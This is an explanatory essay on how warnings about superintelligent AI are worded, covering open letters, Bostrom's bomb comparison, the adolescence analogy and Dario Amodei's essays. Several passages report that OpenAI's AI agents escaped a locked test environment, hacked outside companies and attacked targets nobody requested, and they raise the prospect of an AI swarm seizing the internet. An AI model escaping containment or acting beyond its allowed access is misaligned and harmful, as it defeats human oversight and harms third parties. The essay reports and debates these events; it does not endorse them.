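# Urgency and tone in warnings about superintelligent AI

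## What the disagreement over tone is about

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. Several leading AI companies intend to build one. Many researchers, including some at those companies, consider it an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. People who share that view disagree about how to express it. Some want to sound an alarm. Others prefer to convey sober determination, weigh the dangers against the benefits, or start with harms that people already see, such as lost jobs.

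The disagreement reached a wide audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused the leading labs in a post of "gambling with our lives." Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making an AI system's goals match what its developers intend), publicly agreed. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control.

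A writer could report that estimate and that missing plan in any of these ways:

- "Anthropic's own alignment chief thinks there is a better than one-in-ten chance that AI kills every last one of us within ten years, and they still have no plan!"
- "Anthropic's alignment chief puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above one in ten, and the company has no plan yet, so we had better get to work on one."
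- "Anthropic's alignment chief puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above one in ten, and the company has no plan yet. Perhaps it was always going to end like this."

The facts are the same each time, but the tone, meaning the emotional attitude a message conveys, changes from alarm to determination to resignation. Framing, by contrast, is the choice of which aspects of a matter to stress, and in what terms, while the facts stay the same. Someone who reports Hubinger's figure as "at best nine chances in ten that AI leaves some of us alive" is framing it in terms of survival, and could say it cheerfully or in despair.

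Urgency is the claim that action is needed soon, whether or not anyone gives a date. Unlike a tone, that claim can be false, and it can be made calmly. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that same week, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Few sentences from the field are more urgent, though its wording is restrained and it gives no date.

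Salience, finally, is how important people consider an issue relative to others. It is separate from belief, since a voter may accept everything Hubinger wrote and still vote based on electricity costs. Axios noted that worries about jobs, electricity costs and data centers had been turning Americans against AI well before extinction became a common topic.

### Three questions in one

People who call a warning "alarmist" may mean different things. They may think the speaker overestimates the danger. They may accept the estimate but consider panic a poor response to it. Or they may share both the estimate and the fear, but expect frightened listeners to stop listening. The first objection is about how large the risk is, the second is about what attitude fits a risk of that size, and the third is about what wording has good effects on an audience.

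The disagreement over tone involves three questions that call for different evidence. Estimating the size of the risk is a forecasting problem that requires studying AI systems and the companies that build them. The right attitude toward the risk depends on values and prudence, including what there is to gain, who would bear the loss, and whether anyone can do anything about it. How wording affects listeners is an empirical question that surveys and experiments can at least partly settle. Evidence that frightening messages work is not evidence that the danger is great, or vice versa.

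Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk give similar odds of an AI disaster, but Hinton uses them to urge action, while Musk offers consolation. *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, told CBS in April 2025 that he was in the "unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk" on a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI systems take over. He called the figure a "wild guess", but said that people should worry and wanted the public to press governments to do something serious. Musk has cited Hinton for the same range. In remarks carried by Nordot, he said that a 20 percent chance of "annihilation or whatever" still meant that the glass was "80 percent full", and described how he had reconciled himself to a bad outcome. The two estimates are not strictly equivalent, since Hinton meant AI taking control and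 Musk spoke more loosely of "something terrible happening".

A person who will not put a number on the risk of extinction can also agree with Hinton on the need to speak up. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind told Fortune (2026) only that the risk is "not zero" and that anything beyond that was guessing, but she thinks it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk".

Speakers owe an audience an accurate impression of what they believe, as well as good results. In the thread that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced, Coxon complained that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", though he hears the same people express fear. If he is right, the sensible phrasing may well win over more listeners, but it leaves them mistaken about what the speakers believe.

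### How four collective warnings were worded

Open letters are convenient for studying these choices because many people have to agree on every word. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) came first, in March. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, and its co-signers asked every AI lab to "immediately" stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs would not do so quickly, they said, governments should impose a moratorium. Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 early signatories, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total eventually reached 31,810.

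The Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause is urgent in tone until its last paragraph. It describes labs "locked in an out-of-control race" and contains four consecutive questions beginning "Should we", which progress from propaganda to lost jobs to the loss of control of civilization. After quoting OpenAI's remark that independent review might become important at some point, it adds, "That point is now." The last paragraph is more hopeful, offering the prospect of a "long AI summer" in which society enjoys what it has already built. The letter also says that it does not mean a pause on AI development in general. The rest of the letter seems to have overshadowed that qualification, because by 31 March the institute was repeating it in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

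Two months later another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. Signers agreed that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask for a pause, set a deadline or commit to a probability. All the urgency comes from listing extinction from AI with those other dangers. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* that the brevity was meant to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. The statement did unite such experts. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, signed, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

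The Center's own publicity was less restrained than the sentence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) had the headline "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the sizes of two risks. The signers had ranked priorities, and a remote danger can be a high priority if enough is at stake. Ibrahim, with her "not zero", could honestly sign the sentence but would have had more difficulty with the headline. The Center has also since renamed the page, and the same 22 words now appear under the title *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*.

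In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a much larger demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon among the signers. Evangelical leaders and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also signed, and the institute has since counted more than 134,000 signatures.

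The statement's wording suits such a mixed group. The drafters convey urgency in a short preamble by mentioning that companies aim to build superintelligence "in the coming decade". They then list concerns, beginning with economic obsolescence, followed by lost freedom and dignity, and ending with extinction. A pastor or an admiral could sign without having any view on extinction. Even so, the supporters did not agree on what they had signed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces the institute's announcement under a later date. In it, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that "experts want to ban it", and a few paragraphs later the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

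The fourth warning came from inside the industry. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies could be close to automating AI research, with AI systems designing their successors, and that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

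On the first day, akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories in a saved copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the 1,134, 267 withheld their names. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the letter's language as "notably careful and slightly vague". The description is accurate. The letter says that companies "could be close" and that society "may need the option to buy time". The signatories endorsed the same three paragraphs, but their personal comments under the letter vary in tone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and of what we must do "to survive". John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote that he signed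 because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

Two people who both fear extinction then argued over the letter's wording. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), called it masterfully worded. He admired its use of "pace" rather than "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown", and he thought the drafters were right not to state the full scale of the threat, since people could then sign without endorsing a particular view of it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose reply Mowshowitz quotes at length, was glad the letter existed but thought it was "softpedaling". The letter opens with a dramatically better future that is "not guaranteed", and Soares said that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse would not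 begin by talking about better commutes. He called "To realize AI's potential" a "framing device" that assumes AI is good and merely needs care. He also suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean the recent break-in, while signers would have in mind machines that replace humanity. Soares would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

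Mowshowitz preferred that version too, but he defended the published one because many people would not have signed a letter containing the word "stop". So the two men differ very little about the danger, but a good deal about whether a thousand signatures on a mild statement do more good than fewer signatures on a blunt one. Nobody can rerun the letter with the other wording to find out. The press coverage is some evidence, though it could support either side. Within a day CNN's report, which ABC7 Los Angeles ran as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), described the signers as urging the government to slow AI development, which they had taken care not to request. Perhaps the mild wording attracted the signatures and the public got the strong message anyway, or perhaps the careful wording mattered only to the people who signed.

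The phrase "pace the frontier" became more urgent as others adopted it. The employees had asked for tools in case they were needed. In September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws said in a statement posted by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier" were probably "the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe".

### Audiences and positions

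The four texts addressed different audiences. The pause letter was aimed at AI companies, with governments as a fallback. The one-sentence statement served largely to show AI researchers how many of their colleagues were worried, and its preamble mentions the difficulty of voicing such concerns. The superintelligence statement addressed the public, whose consent it made one of its two conditions, and the company employees addressed policymakers in Washington. These audiences interpret the same words differently. Inside a lab, Axios explained, a 10 percent chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but a passenger who heard that figure from Boeing's head of safety before takeoff would not understand it that way.

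Policymakers can also use a warning as political cover. A reader who sometimes speaks to policymakers commented under Mowshowitz's post that they know they cannot judge what is important, so credible public signals free them to act. Another reader expected the employees' letter to achieve little, because the US government does not like to cede decisions about military technology to international bodies. A company's staff may fully believe a warning and still fear that a rival will overtake them if they slow down alone.

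In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared humanity to children playing with a bomb and held that the right attitude was determination. More recently he has argued for weighing the danger calmly against the benefits, as a patient weighs risky surgery. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares maintain in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should say exactly that. Some campaigners would start with harms people already see or expect soon, such as lost jobs or damage to children. Critics who doubt the premise of extinction warnings regard them as hype or as a distraction from these harms.

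## Bostrom in 2014: children with a bomb, and determination as the right attitude

The comparison with children comes from the last two pages of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). At the time, Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where a dozen or so mathematicians, philosophers and engineers studied how humanity might destroy its future. Most of the book is dense and heavily qualified. A reader's anthology, *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016), includes his apology for an "unsightly smudge" of mights and possiblys and his admission that many of his points are probably wrong. He still thought the alternatives were worse, especially the default view that everyone could ignore superintelligence for now.

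In chapter 15, "Crunch time", Bostrom turns to what people should do. In its closing section, "Will the best in human nature please stand up", he describes the attitude they should take and drops most of the qualifiers.

### The bomb and the exam

Bostrom writes that "we humans are like small children playing with a bomb" when faced with an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical event in which an AI becomes able to improve itself and soon far surpasses human minds. He sees a mismatch between "the power of our plaything and the immaturity of our conduct", so even a species of brilliant engineers could be childish in this sense. He says we are not ready for superintelligence and won't be for a long time.

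Bostrom writes that we have little idea when the bomb will go off, though a child who holds it to one ear can hear "a faint ticking sound".

Bostrom argues that humanity can't rely on what a sensible child with a bomb would do, which is put it down gently, back out of the room and find an adult. There are many children, each with a separate trigger, and he calls the chances that all of them will be sensible "almost negligible". He expects some "little idiot" to press the button "just to see what happens". Leaving the room wouldn't help because the explosion would bring down the "firmament", and there is no adult to find.

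Elsewhere in the book he describes how a more mature humanity might act. A world united under a single decision-maker, which he calls a singleton, could take its time and put off machine intelligence until it had improved its schools, its information technology and its ways of making collective decisions. He says humanity already has the technology for this and lacks "merely" the unity and the wisdom.

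The anthology omits Bostrom's paragraph on attitude, but the quotation site Quotewise includes it. Bostrom says that exhilaration would be out of place and that "consternation and fear would be closer to the mark", so he thinks frightened people are nearer the truth than excited ones. But he says the most appropriate attitude "may be a bitter determination to be as competent as ...".

His next comparison, with preparing for "a difficult exam that will either realize our dreams or obliterate them", makes it clearer what fear lacks. A student has good reason to fear such an exam, but the examiners award marks only for what the student knows. Fear is useful if it makes the student study, but it can also prevent study. The word "bitter" fits too, since nobody chose to take this exam and nobody can decline it.

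Bostrom then warns against fanaticism, giving two reasons. The intelligence explosion might be many decades away, and part of the challenge is "to hold on to our humanity", which for him means staying grounded, sensible, good-humored and decent while working on an inhuman problem.

The warning is needed because Bostrom goes on to call reducing existential risk our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". An impersonal perspective also counts possible future lives, and he estimates that there could be at least 10<sup>58</sup> of them. Next to such a number, ordinary obligations can seem trivial. A member of an online reading group on the book asked whether the violinists on the Titanic should have stopped playing and tried to save more lives, and what the answer would be if each of them could have saved thousands of Titanics. Bostrom plainly did not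 want his readers to neglect their ordinary obligations, but he only urged them to be decent and did not argue that the number of possible future lives fails to outweigh those obligations.

### What competence meant in practice

In the rest of the chapter, Bostrom explains some of what being "as competent as we can" involves. He begins, in a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, by equating the value of a discovery with the value of having the information earlier than we otherwise would. If someone proves a theorem that others would have proved twenty years later, the world gains twenty years' use of it, which isn't worth much for a lot of pure mathematics and philosophy. Smarter minds will also be better at answering such questions later. But a method for controlling a superintelligence is of little use if we find it after the superintelligence exists. He concludes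 that people should work on the problems that have a deadline.

In the *New Yorker* article *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), Bostrom explained the same idea by imagining people digging a subway line with little shovels. If a giant bulldozer is due tomorrow, he said, it may be better to put up a signpost so that the machine starts digging in the right place.

Among urgent problems, Bostrom favors those where effort produces a lot of progress and the results would be good in many scenarios and on many moral views. Two kinds of work meet these conditions, according to the reading group's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 29* (Grace, 2015). One is strategic analysis, above all the search for "crucial considerations", ideas that could show a seemingly helpful project to be harmful. Bostrom warns that someone who misses one may do as much damage as a soldier fighting on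 the wrong side. The other is capacity building, which means developing a network of researchers and donors who take the future seriously and can respond to new information. He also mentions technical safety research, better practices among AI researchers, and enhancing human intelligence.

This advice explains why Bostrom stops short of recommending fear. Frightened people want to act at once, and he believed that nobody yet knew which actions would help. A member of the reading group questioned the preference for robustly good projects, since someone who wants the best expected result should not give up any of it for reliability. The same member then suggested that insisting on robustness could be defended as a correction for people's tendency to overrate the benefits of their own plans and underrate the harms.

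None of these measures involves alarming the public. Two years after the book came out, Bostrom told the *Financial Times* in an interview that he doubted "just ringing the bell and screaming" was what the world needed (Thornhill, 2016). He thought it needed to get on with the hard work, and that regulating AI would be premature, apart from particular uses such as self-driving cars and surveillance.

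The book is less helpful on how to do some of that work. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) noted that Bostrom wanted rival AI projects to collaborate but did not explain how to get competing companies to, for example, invest in one another, or how to make engineers more safety-conscious. A reader who finished the book with bitter determination but was neither a mathematician nor a donor would have had trouble knowing what to do next.

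### Testing the comparison

The most informative detail in the bomb passage is that every child has a trigger. If each of *n* children independently has a probability *p* of pressing their trigger in a given year, the chance that the year passes safely is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a hundred children who are each 99 percent reliable, that chance is about 37 percent for one year and about 13 percent for two, so an explosion is likely even if every child is very well behaved.

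By the same formula, the chance of a safe year rises to 95 percent if only five children have triggers. Bostrom's "almost negligible" chance therefore depends on how many developers could build a superintelligence, a number he does not give. If there are few, an agreement among them is at least conceivable. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* hoped for something like this.

The comparison is weaker on motives. Bostrom's "little idiot" presses the button out of curiosity, whereas an AI company may go ahead because it expects profits or medical cures, or because it fears that a rival will build the technology first. Competitors who would all prefer to slow down need some assurance that the others will too, rather than the teaching that a curious child needs.

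Bostrom's bomb also has both a clock and buttons, which call for different responses. A ticking bomb will explode unless somebody learns to defuse it, while one that only has buttons is safe as long as nobody presses them. People who argue today about whether anyone can stop AI development are, in effect, arguing about which kind of bomb it is.

Bostrom also takes for granted that a bomb in a nursery has no benefits, so a wise adult would take it away for good. He did not want that for AI. He told Thornhill that it would be "a tragedy" if superintelligence were never developed, and the published description of his book includes the question of how one could achieve "a controlled detonation", which sounds more like the useful blasting done in a quarry. The sociologist Steve Fuller, in an essay for the IEET, a technology think tank, complained that Bostrom treated risk "as a threat rather than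 as an opportunity". That is a fair criticism of the bomb comparison, but it applies less well to the exam comparison, because the exam might realize our dreams. Bostrom's later comparison with risky surgery included both the danger and the benefit.

Bostrom's comparison of humanity to children with a bomb allows that we may grow up, but what matters is whether we do so before the bomb goes off. He says we will not be ready for a long time, and admits he has little idea when it will go off. One member of the reading group took the comparison as a reason to wait. This reader wrote that humanity needed maturity more than "safer weapons or smarter inventors", and should take the risk of developing AI only once it had stopped learning from disasters after the fact. Bostrom would presumably have answered that whoever is least patient will determine when AI is developed.

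Finally, the bomb metaphor implies certain death if the bomb goes off. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build human-level AI, objected to this sort of certainty in a review article also called *Superintelligence*. Goertzel (2015) agreed that some of the arguments for existential risk had a logical foundation. But he thought that Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose ideas the book draws on, often argued that a terrible outcome was possible and then talked as if they had shown it to be likely. The word "bomb" is a good example, because it presents as settled a danger that the book's earlier chapters had argued for with many qualifications.

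The image of children with a bomb supports determination only if effort can change the outcome. Children who cannot put the bomb down, run away or fetch help might as well despair or go on playing. Bostrom addressed this in the *Financial Times* interview. He said that some of his critics thought the problem of controlling a superintelligence was easy or would never arise, while others thought it was impossible to solve. Neither group saw any need to make an effort. Bostrom believed that the problem might be hard but soluble if enough mathematical talent got to work early enough, in which case determination is a reasonable response.

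He also said his position was "not sensitive to one's level of optimism", because some of the work makes sense whether the risk is 1 percent or 80. This is true of measures that require little sacrifice, such as research, but much less true of those that require a lot. A worldwide prohibition on superintelligence would be far harder to justify at 1 percent than at 80.

The exam comparison also has a weakness, because a student's result depends mostly on that student's preparation, whereas one careless child with a trigger can set off the bomb for everyone. The competent children must therefore persuade the others, and Bostrom doesn't say what tone they should use.

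### Reception from 2014 to 2016

A few cases suggest that readers remembered Bostrom's image of children with a bomb better than his advice to respond with determination. Khatchadourian quoted the children and the ticking on the first page of his profile, and ended the quotation there. Thornhill also quoted the opening of the passage, and a pull quote beside the interview replaced "an intelligence explosion" with "AI", so the bomb stood for AI in general. Among the first thirty quotations from the book on Goodreads, one ends with the line about the little idiot, another is only that line, and none includes the advice about determination. By 2016 Bostrom had, in Thornhill's words, "a reputation as an AI doomster", and he began the interview by stressing how excited he was about AI.

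The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, and supporters compared it to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 warning about pesticides. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it. Musk, who would soon back the newly founded OpenAI, wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Khatchadourian observed that the people who said AI was not a problem tended to work in AI. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". The Microsoft researcher Jaron Lanier thought that the subject was really religion, and that people do not like to criticize other people's religions.

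In his review, Brundage judged that Bostrom had demolished the "null hypothesis" that people could go on ignoring the risks of superintelligence, but he would not commit to the claim that reducing them was "the essential task of our age". He was impatient with opinion pieces that tried to refute Musk and Gates by listing things AI could not yet do. Bostrom had allowed that highly intelligent systems might be decades away, but argued that the safety problem was hard enough that work on it should start anyway.

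Goertzel called the book a "gloomy, erudite tome" and found almost all of its central ideas in Yudkowsky's earlier writing. He thought the two writers differed mainly in tone. Yudkowsky wrote for young enthusiasts who wanted to belong to an exclusive club, whereas Bostrom addressed "the sober, buttoned-down grown-up world" so clearly that readers could not help taking the ideas seriously. This is one man's impression, and Bostrom's Oxford post and more systematic argument may also have helped. Still, Goertzel was a critic with no wish to promote the book's conclusions, and his account is early testimony that a calm tone can persuade people to consider an alarming idea.

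### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known reply came from Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview that *Superintelligence 29* quotes, Ng compared preventing AI from turning evil to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said Mars might be crowded and polluted one day, but that was hundreds of years off and nothing productive could be done about it now. He thought evil AI might likewise be hundreds or even thousands of years away, and he was more concerned about machines displacing workers.

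Ng claimed that dangerous AI was very distant and that nobody could usefully work on it yet. A member of the reading group found the second claim "somewhat reasonable" for technical research, since human-level AI seemed to require ideas that nobody had had. But the member pointed out that everyone would notice a crowded Mars, whereas the moment when safety research became feasible might pass unnoticed or come too late. The member suggested that skeptical researchers name in advance a sign that would change their minds, such as an AI passing some test of human-like performance.

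The claim about timing was an outlier even then. A survey Bostrom cited put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10 percent by 2030 and 50 percent by 2050, and Goertzel expected it within one or two decades. In 2026, "hundreds of years" looks badly wrong. Superintelligence has not arrived, but the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* thought their companies could be close to automating AI research. Ng had also named Yoshua Bengio as one of the thoughtful researchers who criticized the "hype" about superintelligence, but Bengio signed the *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023.

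Bostrom's own forecasts were also sometimes too slow. In the book he guessed that a program might beat the world champion at Go in about a decade, but Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, less than two years after publication. One of his two reasons for avoiding fanaticism was that the intelligence explosion might be "many decades off". That reason is much weaker now, so his plea for common sense and decency has to be justified mostly without it.

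## Adolescence, tiger cubs and other analogies of immaturity and danger

Bostrom compares humanity to children with a bomb, whose prospects are poor. Other writers on existential risk compare it to a teenager, old enough to do terrible damage but likely, with some care, to grow up. People who use this comparison tend to sound both serious and hopeful.

The astronomer Carl Sagan used the phrase "technological adolescence" for the period when a species can destroy itself but has not yet learned restraint. He was thinking mainly of nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s he argued that a single radio message from another civilization would be encouraging, whatever its content, because it would show that a species can survive this stage.

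The philosopher Toby Ord, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, developed the comparison to adolescence in *The Precipice* (2020). If humanity lasts a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, then its first 200,000 years correspond to the first sixteen of an eighty-year human life. Ord thinks humanity also behaves like a teenager, with fast-growing powers, little self-control and a taste for risk. He proposes judging a whole civilization by the virtues we look for in a person, and finds that ours lacks prudence and patience. He advises reducing the risk to a low level and keeping it there before deciding, without hurry, what to do with the future. He called himself an optimist, though he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six.

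### Amodei's rules for talking about risk

Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* takes up Sagan's phrase. It begins with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which a panel asks an astronomer what single question she would put to an alien civilization. She would ask "How did you do it?", meaning how the aliens survived their technological adolescence. Amodei wishes we had the answer. He believes humanity is entering a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable", and is unsure whether our institutions are mature enough for the power they are about to get.

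He then gives three rules for discussing the danger. The first is to avoid "doomerism", by which he means the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, any "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. He considers the belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling. In his view, some of the least sensible voices became the loudest in 2023 and 2024. They sounded like preachers or science fiction writers and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and the backlash left politicians interested only in AI's opportunities. He also thinks nobody should present AI's benefits as a prophecy of salvation.

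Amodei's second rule is to acknowledge uncertainty, since AI may advance more slowly than he expects and some of the risks may never materialize. His third is to intervene "as surgically as possible". He argued that governments should start with simple rules that impose little burden, because regulation often backfires and the skeptics might be right. He thought much stronger action might become necessary, but only given "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

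His claims are still strong. He describes an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies, and thinks it could arrive within one or two years. He says a competent security official would probably call it the most serious threat in a century. He can feel "the clock ticking down", wants to "jolt people awake", and closes with "We have no time to lose." But he says that if we act decisively and carefully, "our odds are good".

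Amodei is optimistic partly because he disagrees with pessimists on a technical point. They argue that power helps with almost any goal, so an AI that learns to pursue many goals will learn to seek power, and will eventually take it from us. He replies that people have mistaken a vague conceptual argument for proof. The models Anthropic studies seem to have picked up a range of humanlike personas from human writing, and don't single-mindedly pursue one goal. He accepts a weaker argument, that AI systems are hard to control and some of their odd behaviors will be persistent and destructive. He thinks this makes the danger real, but not inevitable "or even probable, from first principles".

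Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Quartz was more sardonic, calling the warning "urgent, sweeping, and delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Mowshowitz, who fears that AI could cause human extinction, wrote in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the essay was good in many respects and suited to newcomers who would listen because of who had written it.

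In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is much angrier. He commends Amodei for speaking openly about risk but calls his portrait of "doomers" a straw man. He asks how anyone can discuss a plan to build a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", Amodei's own phrase, without sounding like a science fiction nerd. The criticism is fair, since Amodei opens with a film about aliens and names his chapter on rogue AI after a line from *2001*. Häggström also objects that Amodei answers the power-seeking argument largely by citing his years of experience in the lab, when he owes readers the reasoning. He finds Amodei's heroic last paragraph appalling because it suggests to him that Amodei might launch a superintelligence without asking the rest of humanity for consent.

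### Do civilizations usually grow up?

Comparing humanity to an adolescent is more reassuring than comparing it to a small child with a bomb, because adolescents normally survive. In rich countries, well over 99 percent of ten-year-olds live to be twenty, and most become more sensible without anyone planning it. A reader who accepts that humanity is in its adolescence therefore also accepts, without any argument, that such periods usually end well. Ord's own estimate of a one-in-six chance of disaster contradicts this, since it is far higher than the risk in a normal adolescence.

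We know from billions of cases that teenagers mature. Their bodies evolved to do so, and most grow up among adults who have been through it themselves. Humanity is the only case of its kind that anyone has observed, and the message Sagan hoped for from another civilization has not come.

Amodei writes that humanity has a way of finding the strength and wisdom to prevail, "seemingly at the last minute". In a LessWrong forum discussion, *On the Adolescence of Technology*, someone compared this record to those of Inspector Clouseau, the Flash and Buffy the Vampire Slayer. A reader replied that Amodei does, after all, run a company called Anthropic, a pun on the "anthropic shadow". This is the idea that a record of survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be left to observe a disaster that killed everyone. Survivors would see a clean record whether the chance of such a disaster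 had been 1 percent or 90 percent.

Another comment in the thread doubted that the shadow is real. Even if it is, it hardly applies to nuclear war, which would probably have left survivors who remembered it. Eighty years without one is therefore some evidence that humanity can restrain itself, at least with a weapon that does nothing until someone launches it.

Amodei is more convincing when he lists specific reasons for hope, such as the thousands of researchers working on how to steer AI, the companies that accept real costs to stop their AI from helping with bioweapons, the first safety laws and a worried public. These are reasons to think that effort may succeed, but they don't justify the word "adolescence", which suggests that a good outcome is the default.

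The comparison also leaves unclear how fast AI should be developed. The UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* likened humanity, as Amodei describes it, to a teenager with the keys to a supercar. Most parents would take the keys away for a few years, and Ord's call for patience also favors waiting. But in January, Amodei thought nobody could take them. He called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because other companies would build it nearly as fast and authoritarian countries would never agree to stop. The most he hoped for was to deny those countries advanced chips and use the resulting lead to build more carefully.

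### From growing up to slowing down

By June 2026 Amodei was using a different analogy. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. The problem is now slowness rather than immaturity, since Treebeard is old and wise but too slow for the army that is cutting down his forest.

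The bigger change came on 12 September, a few days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace", and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that OpenAI's escaped agents had behaved like a fanatically devoted collective, attacking targets nobody had asked them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

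He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic would do whether or not others did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were so weak that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

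Amodei had said in January what sort of evidence would change his mind, and some of it emerged over the summer, so his change of position was consistent with his own criteria. His geopolitical objection is harder to reconcile with the new position, because a break-in by American AI agents doesn't make autocracies more willing to stop. He now relies on export controls and talks with China to address that unwillingness.

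His tone changed less than his request did. In January he imagined the same test playing out on thousands of worlds. In September he asked for much more, but in a more businesslike tone, since the plan is largely about evaluators and verification.

Most of Dario Amodei's rivals welcomed his call for a slowdown in AI. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed him, with Musk saying "Dario is right." Microsoft's Satya Nadella liked the embedded evaluators but did not want "a handful of entities" in control. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each lab should handle its own safety, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said market forces were enough. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that President Trump blamed "very negative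 forces" for exaggerated concerns.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He wanted someone other than Amodei to set the pace.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that people's choices determine the odds and that good choices could make the risks very small. He now compared AI development to a journey that had reached its "most treacherous stretch" and called for slower driving. He still opposed a pause, but proposed a law that would, among other things, make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. In the meantime,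 Anthropic would wait 14 days as an experiment.

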